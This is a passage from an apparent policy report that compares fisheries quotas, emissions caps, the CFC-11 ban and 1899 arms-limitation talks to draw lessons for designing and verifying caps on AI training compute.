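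Developers would race in the same way under a cap on the world's total training compute if nobody divided the total among them. A limit on the size of each run avoids this, because one developer's run does not use up another's allowance. The exceptions are consistent with the worry that limiting pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning.

A catch share can also give its owner a reason to support restraint. If the fleet catches less now, the stock can grow, and the same percentage share will be worth more later. A share of permitted training compute would have this effect only if waiting increased the amount that developers could safely use, for example by giving researchers time to solve a safety problem.

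### Rules that limit yearly changes

Scientific advice can change sharply from year to year, which makes it hard for fishing companies to plan. In 2004 the EU adopted recovery plans for cod and hake that normally kept each year's catch limit within 15% of the last. If A(t) is the advised catch for year t and T(t) is the limit, the rule is

T(t) = A(t), but at least 0.85·T(t−1) and at most 1.15·T(t−1)

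The upper bound works like a growth cap of 15% a year, but the lower bound has no counterpart in the proposals for compute. The plans also allowed exceptions. According to a briefing by IEEP, an environmental policy institute, ministers had to choose a lower catch limit if a stock was below its minimum level and they did not expect the usual rule to restore it. An earlier version of the hake plan required limits low enough for the stock to grow by at least 10% a year, but the final version dropped this requirement.

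Canada and the United States manage Pacific halibut through the International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC). From 2001 its staff generally used a rule they called "slow up, fast down":

T(t) = T(t−1) + k·[A(t) − T(t−1)]

Here k is about one third when the advised catch is above last year's limit and one half when it is below. Suppose last year's limit was 60 million pounds. If scientists now advise 90 million, the limit rises to 70 million, and if they advise 30 million, it falls to 45 million.

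One reason for such a rule is that the advice may be wrong. The fisheries scientist Ana María Parma notes that estimates of the halibut stock changed substantially from year to year, mostly because of new methods and survey data. Following every change would have disrupted the fishery unnecessarily. The commission's staff estimated that "slow up, fast down" would leave about 3% more halibut in the sea over the long term than following the advice exactly (IPHC 2011).

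Simulations of similar rules gave mixed results. *An evaluation of multi-annual management strategies for ICES roundfish stocks* (Kell, Pilling and colleagues, 2006) modelled eight European stocks of cod, haddock, saithe, whiting and hake over 30 years. The simulations capped the yearly change in catch limits at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, or left it uncapped. Like real managers, the simulated ones had to rely on imperfect estimates.

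In the long run, tighter bounds on yearly quota changes made both catches and stocks swing more widely. A quota that can change only slightly each year may still be rising after the stock has begun to shrink. The bounds did less harm when a stock was near its target, but they could cause a declining stock to collapse by preventing managers from cutting catches fast enough. Kell and colleagues concluded that catches should change faster when a stock is small or shrinking than when it is large or growing.

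Limits on increases did better in simulations of a later EU cod plan, which allowed catch limits to change by up to 20% a year. De Oliveira, Earl and colleagues (2011) found in *Medium term simulations to answer the question* that the catch limits could not rise as fast as the recovering stocks. Crews therefore took a smaller share of the fish, but in most cases their catches were also lower. The Irish Sea cod stock, which was in poor condition, did worse without the 20% bounds when few young fish joined it. The bounds kept managers from setting the catch limit too high when their information was inaccurate.

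This is encouraging for growth caps, which limit only increases. A cap on compute growth could similarly protect against a regulator that is too optimistic about safety.

### When a stock falls faster than the limit

Suppose the advised catch starts at 100 and falls by 30% a year. The table compares the limits under the EU's 15% rule, without its exceptions, and under "slow up, fast down".

| Year | Advised catch | Limit under the 15% rule | Limit under "slow up, fast down" |
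|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 49 | 72 | 67 |
| 3 | 34 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 24 | 52 | 37 |
| 5 | 17 | 44 | 27 |

After five years, the 15% rule allows crews to take 2.6 times the advised catch, and the halibut rule allows 1.6 times. If the decline continued, this ratio would level off at 1.75 under the halibut rule but keep growing under the 15% rule. The table probably understates the problem, because overfishing would make the advised catch fall faster.

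The weight of halibut large enough to catch fell by half between the late 1990s and 2011. Under the rule, IPHC staff recommended only half of the cut they thought necessary each year, so crews kept taking more than the target share of the stock. The commissioners often allowed even more than the staff recommended. The staff concluded that the rule and the commissioners' decisions had together defeated the commission's policy.

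For 2011 the commission switched to "slow up, full down", which kept the slow increases but made cuts in full. Catch limits fell by 19% that year and by another 18% the next. They have since been fairly stable, and the 2026 total of 29.33 million pounds was 1.3% below the 2025 total, according to Saving Seafood (2026). Gradual change remains attractive, however, and *IPHC Management Strategy Evaluation and Harvest Strategy Policy Updates* (Hicks, Stewart and Wilson, 2023) again listed a 15% bound and "slow up, fast down" among the options the commission could test.

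A compute regulator could copy "slow up, full down" by raising the limit gradually after good news and cutting it at once after bad news. But a cut would achieve less than it does in fisheries, because a lower catch limit immediately leaves more fish in the sea, while a lower training limit doesn't affect the models developers already have.

The EU cod plans had other problems besides the speed of change. The first plan had not reduced fishing enough after four years. The Council of the EU replaced it with *Council Regulation (EC) No 1342/2008* (2008), which required a 25% cut in the fishing mortality rate (how fast fishing kills the stock) in any year when a stock was below its minimum. A review by Kraak and co-authors, *Lessons for fisheries management from the EU cod recovery plan*, found that the second plan had not achieved its required reductions either.

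One reason is that the catch limits applied only to fish that crews brought ashore. A crew that had used up its cod quota could keep fishing for other species and throw the extra cod overboard, usually dead. The plan also restricted fishing effort, but not enough to make up for this. Kraak recommended counting everything crews catch, including what they discard. Leaving experiments out of a compute cap would create a similar gap.

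EU ministers now allow much larger changes for some stocks. For 2027 they raised the Baltic sprat limit by 44% and the central Baltic herring limit by 71%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026). The herring limit was still lower than scientists had recommended. Fisheries managers can justify such large increases when a stock has grown.

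### Catching more to earn a larger quota

When managers introduce individual quotas, they usually give the largest ones to those who have caught the most. In one database of major catch-share fisheries, 54% divided all or nearly all of their quota by past catches, and 91% divided at least some of it this way. A crew that expects quotas therefore has a reason to catch more while catches still count toward its share.

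Alaska's halibut fleet grew from 1,000 vessels in 1975 to 3,600 in 1983. High prices attracted many of the newcomers, but some applicants probably wanted a licence because they expected to receive individual quotas that they could later sell.

The Phoenix Islands Protected Area in the Pacific provides a clearer measurement of how much fishing increases before a rule takes effect, though the rule there was a ban. Satellite data showed that crews more than doubled their fishing effort after the authorities earmarked the area for protection. The extra fishing did damage equivalent to 1.5 years of the fishing that the ban later prevented. These crews had no quota to gain and were only fishing while they still could. Developers facing a compute cap based on their own past use would have the same motive, and could also raise their cap by using more compute beforehand.

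Managers can reduce the incentive by announcing a control date, after which new catches may not count toward a quota. Alaska went further and based its halibut quotas, which took effect in 1995, on catches from several years earlier, so nobody could gain quota by fishing harder just before the system began. There is little direct evidence on how much control dates reduce extra fishing, and they work only if crews believe managers will not move them. They also don't settle what is fair. In a 1994 survey, only 20% of captains thought Alaska's new system would divide the halibut fairly.

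Canada's halibut fishery also lets a crew carry unused quota into the next year, up to 5% of its quota. It deducts any excess catch from the next year's quota. Crews therefore don't have to chase their last few fish in bad weather, but the 5% limit stops them from saving up for a very large catch. A compute cap could treat a developer's unused growth the same way.

### How better boats weaken limits on fishing effort

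Some managers limit the number of boats or the days they may spend at sea, which are easier to count than fish. But Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly, who reviewed more than 50 studies, estimated in 2019 that improvements such as GPS and fish finders increase a boat's fishing power by about 2% a year, according to SeafoodSource. At that rate, ten boats can catch as much after 35 years as twenty could at the start. UBC reports that managers usually ignore this "technological creep".

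If a government froze its fleet at 100 boats, after 20 years they would have the fishing power of 149 of the original boats. To keep fishing power constant, it would have to cut the fleet to about 67 boats over the same period.

Progress can also come in jumps. In 1983 and 1984, halibut crews rapidly switched from J-shaped hooks to circle hooks, which caught about 2.2 times as many fish, a gain as large as forty years of improvement at the average rate. By the mid-1980s, Alaska's most productive areas were open for only two or three 24-hour periods a year, even though halibut were near record abundance. Canada had limited its fleet to 435 vessels in 1979, but crews grew and equipment improved, and by 1990 its season had shrunk to ten days.

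Algorithmic progress weakens a limit on training compute in the same way but much faster. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, that equals about 55 years of technological creep at 2% a year. Fisheries managers can avoid the problem by counting fish instead of boats, but AI capabilities are much harder to measure.

### Hidden catches of southern bluefin tuna

Limits on catches create a different problem, because crews can under-report what they catch. Southern bluefin tuna, which several countries fish under quotas set by an international commission, is among the best-known cases. Most of the catch goes to Japan. In 2006, a review for the commission compared the tuna sold in Japanese markets with official catch reports and found signs that boats had for many years caught far more than they reported. Japan disputed the findings but accepted a much smaller quota.

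Unreported catches also undermined the science. Scientists use reported catches to estimate how many fish are in the sea, so under-reporting can lead them to misjudge the stock and give bad advice about the next quota. Hidden training compute could mislead regulators too. If developers reported only half the compute used to train a new model, its algorithms would look twice as efficient as they were, and regulators would overestimate what other developers could do with a given amount of compute.

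The reviewers found the discrepancy by checking a different point in the supply chain. Inspectors could similarly check developers' reports against chip sales. But fishing companies have to sell their tuna to profit from it, whereas a developer can use a secretly trained model without showing it to anyone outside the company.

### Mackerel and the dispute over shares

The countries that fish for mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic receive the same scientific advice but have been unable to agree on how to divide the catch. In the late 2000s, large numbers of mackerel began appearing in Icelandic waters. Iceland set its own quota, and the Faroe Islands later did the same, while the EU and Norway did not want to give up their established shares. If four countries each claim 30% of the advised catch, they will take 120% of it without any of them exceeding its own quota.

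The four were still negotiating in November 2013, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway and the EU agree to continue talks in the mackerel negotiations* (2013). IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024) reports that those three reached a deal in June 2024, by which time the UK had left the EU. The deal still did not include the EU or Iceland.

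Russia set its own mackerel quota for 2026 at 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5% of the total allowable catch, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The quota was nearly five times Russia's 2004 quota. The 22.5% share implies a total allowable catch of about 300,000 tonnes, although scientists had advised just over 174,000.

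Other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission responded by capping Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes from August 2026. Members may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the limit, and members' vessels may not take fish from those boats. The EU, the UK and Iceland also close their ports to boats carrying too much mackerel, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Blocking chip sales to countries outside a compute cap would put similar pressure on them.

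In September 2026, scientists advised a mackerel catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, because the spawning stock had risen above the minimum they consider safe. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports this as a 102% increase, while *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports it as an 11% cut. Both can be right if the first figure is relative to the previous advice and the second to the actual catch. Countries would then have been catching about 395,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice what the scientists had recommended.

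Under the EU's old 15% rule, the catch limit would have taken about five years to rise as much as the advised catch did in one. British fishermen and processors welcomed the increase but called for a wider international agreement (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). European supermarkets also want a lasting solution for mackerel and herring (Sturgeon, 2026, *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*).

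The mackerel dispute suggests that agreeing on a safe total is not enough to make countries keep to it.

### A biological limit and an unknown one

A fishing quota can be based on the number of fish a stock adds each year, because crews can catch roughly that surplus without shrinking the stock. Scientists often estimate the surplus badly, but they can correct their estimates after the next survey. For training compute, nobody knows which level is dangerous or whether the danger begins at any single level. The experiments on uncertain thresholds suggest that this uncertainty will make cooperation harder.

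The halibut commission had a biological limit to look for, yet it once found that limit by exceeding it. Crews landed nearly 75 million pounds in 1962, and the following year the commission announced that the catch was close to the most the stock could sustain, which it credited to three decades of scientific management. Catches then fell for a decade, to just over 20 million pounds in 1974. Environmental conditions were part of the cause, but the commission had also deliberately raised catches to test its estimate of the limit.

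By the turn of the century, the stock had recovered enough for crews to land more than 70 million pounds again. Developers who looked for the dangerous level of compute in the same way might not be able to recover from exceeding it.

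## The record of emissions limits

Greenhouse gas emissions tend to rise as an economy grows, so governments that limit them have to decide whether the limit should rise too. An absolute limit fixes the quantity a country or company may emit. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, so a growing economy may emit more. Governments have tried both, and have also tried schedules that change the limit by a set amount each year.

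### Limits that grow with output

If Q is a country's emissions and Y is its economic output (GDP), its emissions intensity is Q/Y. An intensity target sets a maximum γ for this ratio, so that

Q ≤ γ·Y

If governments knew future GDP exactly, they could convert either kind of limit into the other. Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003), in *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps*, show that the two differ only when GDP growth differs from the forecast. They simulated Germany in 2010 under an absolute limit and under an intensity target that would give the same emissions if the forecast were correct. Emissions below are in millions of tonnes of carbon, and the carbon price is in 1995 dollars per tonne.

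| GDP growth per year | Emissions, absolute limit | Carbon price, absolute limit | Emissions, intensity target | Carbon price, intensity target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 215 | $324 | 255 | $173 |
| 2.4% (expected) | 215 | $148 | 215 | $148 |
| 0.7% | 215 | $0 | 171 | $122 |

The absolute limit kept emissions at 215 million tonnes, but its cost more than doubled in a boom and fell to zero in a slump. The intensity target kept the cost within about 20% of the forecast and let emissions vary. It was also stricter than the absolute limit when growth was slow, although people often assume that intensity targets are always weaker.

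A government can also combine them. Ellerman and Sue Wing write the mixed limit as

Q = (1 − η)·Q0 + η·γ·Y

where Q0 is the absolute limit and η is a number from zero to one. With η at one half, Germany could have emitted 235 million tonnes in the boom.

The main argument for intensity targets is that countries may be more willing to accept them. A government that doesn't know how fast its economy will grow may refuse to promise a fixed quantity for 2040, but accept a target that adjusts to growth. Jotzo and Pezzey simulated a global treaty in *Optimal intensity targets for emissions trading under uncertainty* and estimated that well-chosen intensity targets could cut emissions by up to 20% more than absolute ones, because countries would commit to more.

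But GDP is only a rough guide to how much a country needs to emit, so tying a limit to it can add errors as well as remove them. Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, worked out when the gain exceeds the loss. An intensity target beats an absolute limit if, approximately,

v_Y / (ρ·v_Q) < 2

Here v_Y is the uncertainty in GDP as a share of its average, v_Q is the same measure for the emissions level that turns out to be best, and ρ is the correlation between the two. If both uncertainties are 4% and the correlation is 0.8, the ratio is 1.25 and the intensity target is better. If the correlation is 0.4, the ratio is 2.5. The target then moves more than twice as far as it should when GDP changes, so a fixed limit would do less harm.

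For small cuts in carbon dioxide, Newell and Pizer put the ratio at 1.1 for the United States, 1.4 for China and 4.0 for Japan, so neither kind of limit is best everywhere. They also warn that companies might raise their output to earn more emission rights. A single industry might expand for this reason, though no country would expand its whole economy. Norwegian cement firms similarly built capacity to win quota.

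Larsen and Dean's 15% limit on capability research is an intensity target of this kind, with a company's total compute in place of GDP. A company could raise its limit by buying more chips.

Ellerman and Sue Wing note that absolute limits are preferable when damage rises steeply with emissions. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, so one year's excess does little additional harm, which is a reason to allow flexibility. If models suddenly become much more dangerous beyond some level of training compute, the same reasoning supports an absolute limit, even an expensive one.

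An intensity target can also require nothing. In 2002 the Bush administration set a goal of cutting American emissions intensity by 18% by 2012. According to Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song, analysts agreed that the goal was indistinguishable from what would have happened anyway. A cap on compute growth would have the same flaw if it allowed 0.4 OOM a year and chip supply grew no faster.

### China's carbon-intensity targets

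Carbon intensity has been China's main climate target since 2009. China first pledged to cut it by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020, and reported a cut of 48.4%, according to Dialogue Earth's *Will China fulfil its key climate pledge?* Progress then slowed, largely because economic stimulus during the pandemic favoured energy-intensive manufacturing. The five-year plan for 2021–25 called for a cut of 18%, but carbon intensity fell by only 7.9% in the first four years.

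The government's yearly figures for the whole period add up to a cut of 12.4%, but in March 2026 the next five-year plan reported a cut of 17.7%, because the government had changed what it counted. Myllyvirta (2026) reconstructed the change in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*. The old measure covered all fossil fuels, including those that factories turn into chemicals. The new one seems to leave out that use and add emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making. Chemical production had grown quickly and cement production had fallen by 30%, so both changes made the reported cut larger.

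The old figures imply that China's yearly emissions rose by 1,430 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025, and the new ones imply a rise of 690 million. Myllyvirta could attribute about half of the difference to the change in scope. The remaining 380 million tonnes might come from an undisclosed exclusion or from gaps in monitoring.

Three energy specialists defended the new measure in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They estimate that the cut under the old scope was 13–15%. They argue that the new scope puts emissions from cement and steel production under a binding target for the first time, and that China's international pledge for 2030 depends on separate national inventories. A wider scope seems sensible, but the government applied it to a period that had already ended and did not publish the method, so outsiders cannot tell how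 much of the improvement was real.

Parties to a compute cap could do the same by redefining what counts as a training run. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring them to report under both the old and new definitions for several years after any change, and to judge each period by the definition in force when it began.

The new plan sets a target of 17% for 2026–30. China would have needed 23% under the original method to meet its international pledge, according to Patel (2026), in *Q&A*. Over five years of growth at rate g, a 17% cut in intensity changes permitted emissions by a factor of

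0.83·(1 + g)^5

Myllyvirta and Schäpe calculate in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that emissions may rise by 3–6% if the economy grows by 4.5–5% a year. The target requires emissions to fall only if the economy grows by less than 3.8% a year.

Officials have promised for several years to control total emissions as well as intensity, which they call "dual control". In August 2025 they issued guidelines for the national carbon market, where companies trade emission allowances. ICAP's *China issues landmark guidelines to transition to absolute cap and expand scope* reports that industries with fairly stable emissions will move to absolute caps from as early as 2027. After that, a factory that produces more will no longer automatically receive more allowances. Starting with stable industries makes the change easier to accept, but caps restrain growth least in those industries.

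The national climate plan of July 2026 again promised dual control (Xinhua, *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030*, 2026), but as of September, China still had no absolute national cap (CREA, *Beyond the headline targets*, 2026). In October the industry ministry issued its own dual-control plan, whose main emissions target was again a 17% cut per unit of output (Yicai, *第一财经研究院碳市场月报*, 2026).

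China has made one absolute promise, to bring net greenhouse gas emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute called this a "big psychological jump" from limiting growth to requiring cuts, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. But the government has not said how high the peak will be. A 10% cut leaves 90 units if emissions peak at 100, but about 97 if they peak at 108. Even an absolute limit gives a country an incentive to emit more beforehand if the limit is measured from a future peak.

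### Aviation's cap on growth above a baseline

Airlines face something closer to a growth cap, with the permitted growth set at zero. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, runs a scheme called CORSIA for flights between participating countries. Airlines may emit any amount, but they must buy credits for the sector's emissions above a baseline. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that someone else has avoided emitting. Joining was voluntary for countries in the first years, and a mandatory phase runs from 2027 to 2035, according to Gordon-Harper.

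The sector's growth factor is (E − B)/E, where E is the sector's emissions in a year and B is the baseline. An airline multiplies its own emissions by this factor to find how many credits it owes. For 2024 the factor was 0.154, so an airline that emitted ten million tonnes owed 1.54 million credits whether it had doubled in size since 2019 or shrunk by half. An airline therefore gains almost nothing by raising its own past emissions, and a new airline owes credits at the same rate as the others. But an airline that limited its growth does not get a lower rate. From 2033, an airline's own growth will count for 15% of the calculation.

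The baseline was originally the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. When the pandemic grounded most flights in 2020, that average fell, and airlines faced paying for growth that would only return them to normal. The European Union (2020) warned that obligations could rise significantly. S&P Global reported that IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimated that dropping 2020 from the baseline would save the industry $15 billion.

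In June 2020, ICAO's council agreed to use 2019 emissions alone as the baseline for CORSIA's 2021–23 pilot phase. It wanted to avoid an "inappropriate economic burden", according to Aviation News Online's *ICAO approves 2019 CORSIA baseline figures*. The Environmental Defense Fund objected in *ICAO Council Bows to Aviation Industry Request* that this in effect suspended the airlines' obligations. Emissions stayed below the 2019 level throughout the pilot phase, so airlines owed no offsets. The growth factor first rose above zero for 2024, according to ICAO (2025).

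ICAO's member states changed the baseline again in 2022, setting it at 85% of 2019 emissions from 2024 onwards. This was a compromise between the original average, which the pandemic had made very low, and the full 2019 level, which would have postponed most payments. Covered flights emitted 361.2 million tonnes in 2024, compared with a baseline of 305.5 million (ICAO, 2025). The table below shows how much the choice of baseline mattered. Its first two rows are new calculations from ICAO's figures, and the first assumes that 2020 emissions were 40% of the 2019 level.

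| Baseline | Credits owed for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020 | About 110 million |
| All of 2019 | 1.7 million |
| 85% of 2019 (the actual rule) | 55.6 million |

The 2020 change was reasonable, since nobody had meant to charge airlines for recovering from a pandemic. It also set a precedent, because the industry learned that it could change the baseline before airlines had to pay anything. A compute cap with a future baseline year would face similar pressure if, for example, an earthquake in Taiwan cut chip supplies that year.

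CORSIA limits only net emissions. IATA (2020) described the scheme as stabilising them at the 2019 level, but that is true only if the credits represent real reductions.

### The EU's schedule of yearly reductions

The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, puts an absolute cap on emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit and can trade allowances with each other. Since 2013 the cap has followed a fixed path:

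Cap(t) = Cap(t−1) − f·B

B is the average yearly quantity of allowances in 2008–12, and f is the linear reduction factor. This is a fixed-path cap with a falling limit.

| Years | Yearly reduction factor |
|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% |
| From 2028, under the 2023 law | 4.4% |

Because B is fixed, the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year and would reach zero around 2040. A compute cap could also rise in equal steps. If the limit grew each year by 58% of its original level, after ten years it would be 6.8 times that level, compared with about a hundred times under compound growth of 58% a year. Its percentage growth rate would fall automatically as models got larger, whereas under compound growth the biggest increases come last.

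In the system's first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments had little reliable data on companies' emissions and gave out more allowances than companies needed. The price crashed in 2006 when the first verified figures revealed the surplus, and by the end of 2007 an allowance cost almost nothing. Companies could not carry these allowances into the next phase, so the surplus ended with the first.

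In the second phase of its emissions trading system, the EU let companies save unused allowances for later. The financial crisis then cut industrial output, and by 2013 companies had built up a surplus of about two billion allowances, roughly a year's emissions. The cap kept falling on schedule but hardly restrained companies, since they could use their saved allowances. If developers could save unused compute growth during a chip shortage, they could weaken a growth cap in the same way.

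The EU first postponed some auctions and then, in 2019, started a reserve that automatically withholds allowances when the surplus is too large. In 2023 it nearly doubled the reduction factor and removed a further 117 million allowances from the cap in two steps, aiming for emissions 62% below the 2005 level by 2030. In return, many manufacturers will keep receiving some free allowances until 2034, while the EU phases in a charge on the carbon in imported goods.

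The EU's reduction factor has no expiry date, so the emissions cap keeps falling even if legislators cannot agree on a new factor. Under a growth cap, deadlock lets the permitted level of compute keep rising, so the EU's schedule is a poor precedent for expecting governments to tighten a growth cap in time.

### Raising output to earn quotas and credits

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are refrigerant gases that warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries agreed to phase them down. For China and most other developing countries, the baseline is their average HFC production or consumption in 2020–22, plus 65% of an older baseline for the gases that HFCs replaced. The limit equals the baseline from 2024, then falls in steps to 20% of the baseline in 2045.

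Governments thus announced the baseline years four years ahead. Each extra tonne produced in 2021 raises the three-year average by a third of a tonne, which raises the limit in every later year. Over all the steps through 2044, that tonne adds about 5.5 tonnes of permitted production. China also divides its national quota among companies according to their output in the baseline years, so each company had the same incentive as the country to produce more in those years.

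Chinese producers added capacity and sold common refrigerants at very low prices, sometimes at a loss, during the baseline years. Prices rose steeply once the quotas applied. This is what one would expect if companies were competing for quota, but it isn't proof, because the pandemic also weakened demand and nobody knows how much they would have produced without the amendment. The older component of the baseline limited what companies could gain by gaming it, since they couldn't change that component by producing more. India and several other countries have a later baseline of 2024–26, so their producers have the same incentive until the end of this year.

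Projects to destroy HFC-23 provide better evidence. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas produced as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under a UN programme called the Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by burning it. Destroying one tonne earned more than 11,000 credits and cost very little, so a factory could make more money from destroying HFC-23 than from selling HCFC-22.

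The programme's designers foresaw that factories might produce more waste to earn credits for destroying it, so they restricted credits to existing plants and limited how much waste each could claim for, based on its past operation. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) examined the plants' monitoring data and found that these safeguards were not enough. Some plants produced less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it, then more when they could again. The programme later tightened its rules, and the EU stopped accepting the credits in its trading system from 2013.

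Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) documented a clearer case in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*. Under a related UN mechanism, the Russian plants at first could not earn credits for producing more waste gas than before. When that safeguard ended, all the projects raised their waste gas production to unprecedented levels. Other explanations are unlikely because the same plants changed their behaviour when the rule changed.

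A compute agreement could create this incentive if it paid developers for cutting compute below a projected level. A developer could announce a huge training run, cancel it and claim the reward. Fixed allowances avoid this, because a developer can sell only what it already holds.

### How air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, which the Kigali Amendment later extended, banned the production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas widely used to make insulating foam. By 2010 countries reported almost no production, and the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling steadily as old supplies leaked out and broke down.

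After 2012 the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) used measurements from remote stations to calculate that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain a rise that large, so someone was probably making the gas again.

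*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced at least 40–60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations in South Korea and Japan recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from particular parts of China. Rigby and colleagues combined these records with weather models and found an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest of the global rise, partly because many regions have no station downwind.

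Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned gas. China's government said the problem was smaller than the air measurements suggested, but it inspected factories, closed illegal producers and expanded its own monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

The treaty survived a large violation, which the violator's government helped to end. But more than five years passed between the start of the rise and the first publication. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of extra emissions, but in Gan's main example of an AI pause, the response window never exceeds twelve months.

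Scientists could detect the CFC-11 violation without entering China or relying on its reports because the gas stays in the air for about fifty years and mixes around the world. Training a model releases nothing comparable. The nearest equivalents are electricity use and waste heat, which satellites and grid records can sometimes reveal.

These signals are weakest for the programmes that matter most. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would draw about 28 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and many ordinary factories use as much. Even if inspectors found such a site, they could not tell from its heat whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. The signal also ends when the training run does, whereas scientists can still detect CFC-11 years after its release.

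A worldwide total would not reveal a small violation either. CFC-11 emissions had to rise by about a quarter before scientists were confident that a violation had occurred. A secret programme using 1% of the world's chips would be smaller than the error in most estimates of installed compute. Inspectors would therefore have to combine heat and power data with chip records and reports from employees.

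### Which limits lasted

The ban on CFC-11 and the EU's cap have lasted longest and grown stricter over time. CORSIA's designers weakened its baseline before airlines had paid anything, then partly restored it. China kept its intensity targets but changed how it measured intensity when it was about to miss one.

The form of the limit explains only part of this. Surplus allowances made the EU's absolute cap ineffective for years, while China beat its first intensity target. Independent measurement seems to matter more. Outside auditors must verify the emissions of companies in the EU, and anyone with the right instruments can measure CFC-11, whereas China sets its own domestic target and measures its own progress. But good data did not protect CORSIA's baseline, because that dispute was over who should pay.

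The agreements also differed in enforcement and funding. EU countries answer to a common court. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the banned substances with countries outside the treaty, and richer members paid for poorer ones to convert their factories. A compute agreement could offer something like those payments by sharing the benefits of AI with countries that join.

The Montreal Protocol also had the advantage that manufacturers found affordable substitutes for CFCs, so most countries could comply without giving up refrigerators or insulation. That advantage would be harder to copy. Better algorithms are the closest substitute for training compute, and they too would make a cap easier to comply with, but they would also let developers reach the capabilities that the cap was supposed to delay.

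## Arms talks over the pace of building

Governments that bargain over armies and navies fear that a rival will break the agreement and use the gain to conquer them, which a country that broke an emissions limit or a fishing quota could not do. Twice before the First World War, governments discussed limiting how fast their forces could grow.

### Russia's proposed halt at The Hague

In 1898 Tsar Nicholas II called for a peace conference, which met at The Hague the following year. Many people expected it to promote disarmament. But according to Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, Russia wanted only to stop armaments from growing and would have left existing forces and the balance of power alone. This was a growth cap set at zero.

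*The Two Hague Conferences*, a history of the 1899 and 1907 meetings, gives Russia's terms at the first. For five years, no country would increase its military budget or the number of troops it kept at home in peacetime. For three years, no country would increase its naval budget, and each would announce in advance how many tons of warships it planned to build. Colonial troops were exempt, and Russia asked for the same exemption in Central Asia and its Far East because those regions were so distant.

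Colonel von Schwarzhoff, the German military delegate, objected that troop numbers are a poor measure of strength because railways, fortresses, the length of military service and the duties of reservists also matter. A country could improve these and become stronger without adding troops, while rivals that could not make the same improvements would be forbidden to respond with more troops. Better algorithms have the same effect under a compute cap.

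The countries also had unequal starting points, and a freeze is most attractive to a country that has just finished building. *The Limitation of Armaments* (Wehberg, 1921) reprints Schwarzhoff's explanation that German law already required the army to grow until 1902 or 1903, so a freeze would have stopped that growth partway. The delegate for Sweden and Norway complained that the plan treated fully modern armies the same as those still reorganising.

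For navies, each government could choose its own starting budget. Critics saw that a government unsure what the others would declare might name a very large figure to be safe, and then build more ships than it would have without an agreement. According to Wehberg, Russia's own delegate said Russia would set its figure about 10% above its current budget.

The 10% margin could have made the limit meaningless. At the 1907 conference, the British delegate Sir Edward Fry reported that military spending by the European powers, the United States and Japan had risen from £251 million in 1898 to £320 million in 1906, or about 3% a year. A naval budget growing at that rate would take just over three years to use up the margin, and by then the agreement would have expired.

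A committee of military experts rejected the army proposal, with only Russia's delegate in favour. Delegates from eight countries objected to the naval proposal and only the Dutch delegate supported it. The conference instead declared that lower military spending was desirable and asked governments to study the question. The second conference repeated the request in 1907.

Some of the technical objections may have been excuses. The Spectator reported on 1 July 1899 that Schwarzhoff had denied that armaments were a burden on Germany. A government that wants no limit has little reason to help define one. But Sweden and Norway's delegate said that his country shared the aim of the proposals and objected only to their form. The problems of measurement and starting points were therefore probably real for some governments.

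### Germany's offer to build more slowly

Germany passed a law in 1900 that would nearly double its navy. Britain imported much of its food by sea and considered naval superiority essential. According to *How Britain Strove for Peace* (Cook, 1914), a wartime pamphlet defending British policy, the British government cut its planned battleships by a quarter in 1906, hoping others would follow. In 1908, Germany sped up its programme, in effect adding four capital ships, the largest class of warship.

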